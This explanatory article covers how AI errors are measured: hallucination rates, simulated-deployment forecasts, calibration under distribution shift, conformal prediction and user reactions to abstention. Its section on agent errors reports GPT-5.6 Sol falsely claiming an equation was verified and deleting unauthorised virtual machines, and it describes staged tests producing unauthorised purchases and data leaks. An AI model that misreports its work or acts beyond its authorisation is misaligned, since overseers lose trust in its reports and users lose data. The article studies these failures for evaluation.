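The rate per claim includes minor errors, while the rate per answer counts only major ones. GPT-5 with reasoning made about 7.5 claims per answer and roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. Only one answer in 21 contained a major error, so most of its errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers. The last column shows that it didn't achieve its lower rates by saying much less than o3.

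Later figures are inconsistent with these. AIgazine, a secondary source, reports from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 that GPT-5 with reasoning was wrong on 1.1% of claims and had a major error in 7.3% of its answers. For a model of the same name, the claim error rate is a quarter of its earlier value, while the rate of answers with a major error is one and a half times its earlier value. A change in the prompts, judge or settings could explain this, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be treated as a single trend. In the later test, GPT-5.2 scored 0.8% and 5.8%, better than GPT-5 on both measures.

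The most recent figures come from an internal OpenAI set of prompts chosen because they tend to cause errors. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, made errors on 16.7% of these prompts with little reasoning, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. With maximum reasoning, its rate was 4.3%, down from about 22%. OpenAI cautions that the result may differ in everyday conversations, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026). The error rate in live use also depends on how much reasoning users choose or pay for, since the model's rate differed fourfold between the two settings.

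### What complaints leave out

User reports are a free way to find some of a chatbot's mistakes, but they cover only the errors users notice. Suppose a model makes 600 obvious errors and 400 subtle ones, and users report 10% of the obvious errors and 1% of the subtle ones. The operator receives 64 reports, 60 of them about obvious errors. If an update removes half of the obvious errors, reports fall by 47% while errors fall by only 30%. Users also sometimes report correct answers as mistakes.

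OpenAI uses complaints to build a difficult test rather than to estimate a rate. It runs a new model on conversations that users of earlier models flagged for factual errors, then records whether the model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. It also cautions readers not to treat the test's error rates as hallucination rates in production, which OpenAI expects to be much lower.

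A test set made up only of conversations where an earlier model went wrong can make a new model look better than it is, even in a comparison. Some of those errors happened by chance and wouldn't recur if the same model tried again, so a new model that was no more reliable on average would still appear to improve on the original answers. Running the old model again on the same conversations removes part of this advantage, but it doesn't show where the new model fails and the old one succeeded, because those conversations never entered the set. DevStyleR reports that GPT-5.4's claims on user-flagged prompts were 33% less likely to be false, but the number that were false to begin with can't be worked out from that figure.

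### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can also estimate a model's live behaviour before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. Judges then count how often the new answers show each of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After release, the same judges grade real traffic to check the forecast. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

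The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. Williams and colleagues were much further off when they forecast that GPT-5.4 would pass off a calculation in its browser tool as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 answers. The measured rate was 35.2. Across all 20 behaviours, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. But where the rate did change by at least half, the method had a smaller error than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

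A good match between forecast and outcome shows that the replay was realistic, but not that the judge was right, because the same judge produced both numbers. A judge that missed half of all fabricated facts would miss them both before and after release.

The categories also cover only part of what users call hallucination. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that, compared with GPT-5.5, concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and false claims of completed work by about 30%. It described the rate of fabricated facts as very low. For this kind of behaviour, its judges look at the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, so an honest mistake about a date probably wouldn't count.

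OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Independent auditors have no access to private conversations, but they could get a rough estimate from public ones. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Errors in what an agent does

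An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can do harm without writing a false sentence. OpenAI's example of routine work for GPT-6.1 Terra is copying details from invoices into accounting software. If the agent enters £1,450 instead of £1,540 and reports that it has processed all 40 invoices, a grader who reads only the report will find nothing wrong. The operator has to compare the entries with the invoices. The invoices serve as an answer key here, and two clerks could check a random sample in an afternoon.

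An agent's statements about its own work are also easier to check than most facts, if the operator keeps a log of its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol once changed a draft research paper at OpenAI to say that an equation had been computed and verified, when the script had just inserted the expected result. A judge with web access could not have checked this claim online, but anyone who read the script could see the problem.

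Whether an action was what the user wanted is harder to grade. In another case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. To recognise such an error, a judge needs the user's instructions, the state of the system and the full sequence of actions. These records often contain passwords, code and customer data that few outsiders are allowed to see.

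OpenAI measures these errors mainly in staged tasks. It gave its models office work in realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and other traps. When the models were not told when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended results such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When they were told, as they are by default in the versions users get, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, the figures can be used to compare models, but not to predict how often an ordinary office will have a problem.

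Replaying real agent tasks is difficult because the files and websites have changed since the original run, and letting a new model act on live systems could cause damage. OpenAI instead has another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code from the time of the run and a record of past tool calls. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and the record, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge chose it 42% of the time. All of these were coding tasks by OpenAI employees, and the company warns that the results don't directly measure safety among its customers.

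## Keeping confidence estimates useful after launch

An operator usually chooses a confidence threshold using questions collected before launch, but later questions may differ, which researchers call distribution shift. This can happen to a support chatbot when a new product brings unfamiliar questions, the refund period changes from 30 days to 14, someone rewrites the help pages the chatbot searches, or the provider replaces the model.

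### How a fixed threshold fails

Suppose a chatbot shows an answer only if its confidence is at least 80%. On easy questions, 80 of every 100 answers pass the threshold, and 95% of those are right. On hard questions, 40 of every 100 pass, and only 60% of those are right. In the table, only the mix of easy and hard questions changes.

| Share of hard questions | Answers shown per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of shown answers |
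|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 70.8 | 5.2 | 93% |
| 50% | 60 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 83% |
| 80% | 48 | 34.4 | 13.6 | 72% |

With an error penalty of 3, the chatbot scores about 55 points per 100 questions on the first mix and about -6 on the last. The model doesn't change between mixes. It was always overconfident on hard questions, but these supplied only about 5% of the answers shown in testing, so the problem wasn't visible in the overall figures. If at least 80% of the shown answers were right on each kind of question, accuracy would be at least 80% on any mix.

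The operator could notice the fall from 76 shown answers to 48 without checking any of them. A changed fact doesn't cause a similar drop. When the refund period changes, customers ask the same questions and the model answers with the same confidence, but the answers are now wrong.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new data using only labelled old data and unlabelled new data, unless it assumes something about how the old and new data are related. For example, two situations could look identical until someone checks the answers, even though 75% of the answers are right in one and 25% in the other. Stating 50% confidence would be off by 25 points in both, and any other figure would be off by more in one of them.

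A change in accuracy is also a weak warning that calibration has worsened. Afrin and Shihab had 13 judge models state the probability that an answer was correct, fitted corrections to those probabilities on one kind of task, and applied them to another. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks correlated at only 0.25 with how badly the correction failed, and the margin of error included zero. Ovadia and colleagues, cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), found that calibration can get worse while accuracy partly holds up.

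*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) gives an extreme example, using a probe trained to judge whether a video model had seen enough of a clip to answer a question. On another benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time with its old threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen on the new data. Its scores still contained useful information, but the old threshold divided them in the wrong place.

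### Finding the new threshold

To repair a threshold, an operator labels a random sample of recent answers as right or wrong, including answers the threshold withheld. The operator then groups the answers by confidence and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes this plot, called a reliability diagram, in which a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal.

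Suppose the operator labels 400 answers and gets these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers labelled | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 160 | 147 | 92% |
| 80–90% | 100 | 76 | 76% |
| 70–80% | 80 | 50 | 63% |
| Below 70% | 60 | 24 | 40% |

With a penalty of 3, an answer is worth showing only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The 80 answers with confidence between 70% and 80% lose 40 points (50 right minus three times 30 wrong), so the new threshold should be about 80%. The total alone would hide this loss, because all the answers above 70% confidence are together 80% right, which is more than the required 75%.

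The 76% figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the operator can't be sure that answers in that group are worth showing. The wrong choice would usually lower the score only slightly, because showing an answer and withholding it earn nearly the same score when accuracy is close to 75%.

The operator should repeat this check after every model change, since a new model can be more accurate and still need a different threshold. Running the saved questions through the new model before the switch shows what the provider has changed, as long as someone updates any outdated answers. A fresh sample afterwards shows whether users are asking different things. The operator should also repeat the check after editing the instructions. Antunes and colleagues cite a comparison in which swapping the "yes" and "no" labels on two descriptions changed about half of a hosted decision model's answers.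 They list control over versions and thresholds among the reasons for an organisation to run its own small model.

### Temperature scaling

An operator can also correct the confidence figures themselves. Temperature scaling does this with one number, T. If q is the model's confidence and q′ the corrected one, then

ln(q′ / (1 − q′)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) / T

A T above 1 moves the confidence figures towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. At T = 2, 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75%, 60% becomes 55%, and 50% stays the same. The operator chooses the T that gives the best log score on the labelled answers. The arithmetic is the same as for the temperature setting that controls how much a model's wording varies, but here it changes only the confidence attached to each answer.

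Platt scaling, a method similar to temperature scaling, multiplies the log-odds (the left side of the formula, before correction) by one fitted number and adds another. Adding the second number can raise or lower all the confidence estimates together, which temperature scaling cannot do.

Temperature scaling needs few labels because it fits only one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports Li and Yang's finding that as few as 50 labelled examples from the new setting are enough to recover most of the lost calibration. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the old task. Each of their tests used only 24 questions, so the averages are more reliable than any single case.

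Temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve AUROC. It also never moves an estimate across 50%, so it couldn't have helped the video probe, whose old threshold needed to change. An operator with a single threshold may not need temperature scaling, because raising the threshold from 75% to 90% withholds the same answers as applying T = 2 and keeping the threshold at 75%. Corrected estimates are more useful when people will read them or when customers set different thresholds.

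Models trained for calibration still need these checks. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The models' calibration on unfamiliar questions improved, but the paper still describes it as challenging.

### A small test of Jev

TypeSafe says its decision model Jev, which chooses among fixed options and gives each one a probability, returns calibrated probabilities. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports a check that Islam's firm, Verne, ran on 30 September 2026. Islam notes that TypeSafe judges Jev by how often it agrees with larger models, not by whether its answers are correct.

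Verne asked Jev to sort messages from a public dataset into 77 kinds of request. Jev was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. It stated 100% confidence for 41% of the messages, and 97.5% of those answers were right. Of the answers with 60–70% confidence, only 44% were right.

Fitting one temperature on 50 labels cut the typical calibration error on the remaining messages by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels reduced the error only to 0.058, presumably because a single number can only stretch or compress the whole scale. No temperature could help with the 6.2% of messages for which Jev gave the right option a probability of exactly zero. About 58–60% of the messages could skip a human check when the threshold was set on labelled data to make 95% of the automatic decisions right.

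This is one firm's experiment on one dataset and one version of Jev. The calls to Jev cost less than ten cents in total, but a firm repeating the experiment with its own messages would also have to pay people to label some of them.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, found that Jev was instead underconfident when it extracted facts from Texas police reports of road crashes. They compared its probabilities with 2,416 judgements by people who couldn't see its answers. Recalibration cut the error by a factor of 3.3, but a temperature that corrected Jev on the banking messages would have made these probabilities worse. Rafe and Das also ran two frontier language models on the same reports and found that only one was calibrated as delivered, so they recommend checking each model separately.

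The crash study also shows a problem with rare events. Jev gives probabilities to two decimal places, so it can't distinguish a chance of 0.1% from one of 0.4%, and several of the facts were rarer than its smallest step, 1%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a model detects rare events, because a model can score well by always answering "no". Rafe and Das therefore set their target for the records that Jev flags, and calculated how many of those a person must read to reach it.

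### Labels that mislead

Rafe and Das used a stated sampling design to choose records for people to label. Labels that operators already have, often from complaints, can make a model look much less accurate than it is, though many operators will be tempted to use them. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, and 900 are right. Users dispute 40 of the 100 wrong answers and 18 of the 900 right ones, so only 18 of the 58 disputed answers, or 31%, are right. An operator who fitted a correction to these disputed answers would lower 90% confidence to 31%, and might withhold answers that are right nine times in ten.

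Labelling only the answers that users saw causes a different bias, because it provides no evidence about confidence levels below the threshold. If a new model's answers at 70% confidence are right 85% of the time, an operator who never checks withheld answers will keep withholding them. The company chatbot described earlier has the reverse problem, because nobody routinely checks the answers it gives to customers. Its withheld answers are easy to label if the system saves them, since staff deal with every question it passes on.

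Operators can fix this by labeling a random sample of answers from every confidence level and weighting each one by how many answers it represents. This is harder with a model trained to abstain, because it may never produce the answer it withheld. The operator would have to prompt it again for a guess, and those guesses might differ from the answers it would have given under a lower threshold.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

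Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a bank wants to sort messages with sets that are right at least 90% of the time:

1. It labels 99 messages and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right option.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85.
3. For each new message, it keeps every option whose score would be no higher than 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

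If the model gives "lost card" 60%, "stolen card" 25% and "card not arrived" 10%, the set contains the first two. The bank might automatically handle messages whose set has only one option and send the rest to a person.

The guarantee holds because, if the new message resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets. For example, on Verne's figures, a 95% guarantee with this scoring would require sets of all 77 options, because Jev gave the right option a probability of zero in 6.2% of messages.

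The argument requires the test and live cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) states the same condition for the conformal methods it compares. Distribution shift violates it. The guarantee also applies only to the average across all cases. If 80% of messages are easy and their prediction sets contain the correct answer 95% of the time, the sets for hard messages can be right only 70% of the time and the overall rate will still be 90%. If the share of hard messages then rises from 20% to 60%, the overall rate falls to 80%.

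*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that its method's guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, and tests the method under those conditions. When the language changed, the method's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. One variant did well on familiar questions but worse than token probabilities when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another. Testing before launch may therefore not show which method will work best afterward.

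### What people think a model knows

Accurate confidence is of little use if readers misjudge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people in the United States a model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was correct. Nature Machine Intelligence published the study in January 2025, according to the team's university, UC Irvine (2025). The table compares how well the models' internal confidence and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

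| Model and type of question | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, and they generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Longer explanations raised their estimates of accuracy but didn't help them tell which answers were right.

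The team also had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates followed the wording. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. But the researchers simulated this by selecting the cases in which the wording fit. Nobody used a model whose wording was consistently reliable, so the study can't show whether people would learn to depend on it.

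Matched wording didn't improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert.

### Wording, marks and citations

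Newer work suggests that cautious wording often changes how much people rely on a model without helping them judge which answers to rely on. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate. A model that hedges on everything may therefore discourage people from accepting its right answers as much as its wrong ones.

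Where a warning appears also affects how people respond to it. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more often when it marked uncertainty on individual tokens, but they were no better at spotting errors. When it marked uncertainty on each relation in an answer, they clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. A single rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final decision.

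*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews studies in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, but citations also increased trust when the sources only weakly supported the answer. The paper distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice to act on advice. A product team that only asks users whether they trust its chatbot won't learn whether they rely on the right answers.

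### How people rate abstentions

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested abstention with 599 people. Each person saw 18 questions with replies written in advance. The system abstained on none, two (11%) or four (22%) of the questions, depending on the group. In some groups it also gave a short reason for abstaining, such as having found conflicting information.

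People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with abstentions. Hallucinations ranked in between, although people rated them as less accurate than the correct answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, unexplained abstentions scored about 1.2. Adding a reason raised this to 1.9 when the system abstained twice, but the rise to 1.4 when it abstained four times wasn't statistically significant.

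Even so, the groups rated the system as a whole similarly on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred, by about 0.4 points, the system that never abstained. They were also worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations.

Abstaining didn't make people think the system's other answers were more accurate. They had no reason to think so in this experiment, because the abstentions replaced equal numbers of correct and false answers, so half of the answers given in every group were wrong. A real system that abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong would be right more often when it did answer, and users might eventually notice. The experiment also lasted about 17 minutes, and wrong answers had no consequences for participants, so it is weak evidence about how people respond after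 acting on a false answer and being harmed by it.

The satisfaction ratings matter most for training. If a developer rewards a model for replies that people prefer, and people prefer a false answer to none, the model will learn to guess. Nahar and colleagues warn about this. Rewarding guesses would also work against the rewards for calibration and abstention described earlier. A developer could reduce this problem by having raters check the facts before choosing between two replies.

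### Would caution drive users away?

In September 2025, Wei Xing argued in Live Science that OpenAI's proposal to reward abstention would ruin ChatGPT as a business. *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* predicts that users would quickly leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Xing also argued that estimating uncertainty takes much more computing, which would be too expensive for a free or cheap service with millions of users. Xing makes an exception for uses such as medical diagnosis, finance and supply chains, where errors cost more than the extra computing.

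The 30% figure is doubtful. Xing calls it a conservative estimate based on OpenAI's analysis, but the analysis covered facts that appear only once in the training text, such as obscure birthdays. It didn't measure how often people ask ChatGPT about such facts, and many requests are for help with writing, code or a document that the user supplies. High abstention rates on hard factual tests also don't predict how often a model would abstain in ordinary use.

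The evidence on how users react to uncertainty is mixed. Xing cites an air-quality project in Salt Lake City where people paid less attention to displays that flagged uncertain measurements, but gives no numbers. Nahar's results support the claim that people dislike abstentions, but not the prediction that this dislike would turn them against the whole product, at least when it abstains on up to 22% of questions. Ratings after one session don't show whether users would come back. A company could find out by varying the threshold for abstaining among real users and following them for several months.

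Developers can also help a model abstain less often by giving it search tools. Storchan argues in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* that memorised facts matter less once a model can find and use reliable sources. He points out that GPT-5.2 scored 39% on a test of factual recall, compared with 51% for GPT-5, but 58% on software engineering, compared with 42%. Search doesn't help when no source has the answer, and each search costs money and takes time.

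Xing is right that some ways of estimating confidence are expensive, such as taking five samples for every question. But the cheaper methods described earlier, such as asking once for several candidate answers, add little to the cost. With calibration training, the developer pays much of the cost before launch, once for all users.

An operator can also use the expensive methods only for doubtful cases. If one call gives a good enough estimate for 70% of questions and the other 30% each need four more samples, the average is 2.2 calls per question instead of five. That may still cost too much for a free trivia app, but a bank that would otherwise pay someone to read every message could easily justify it.
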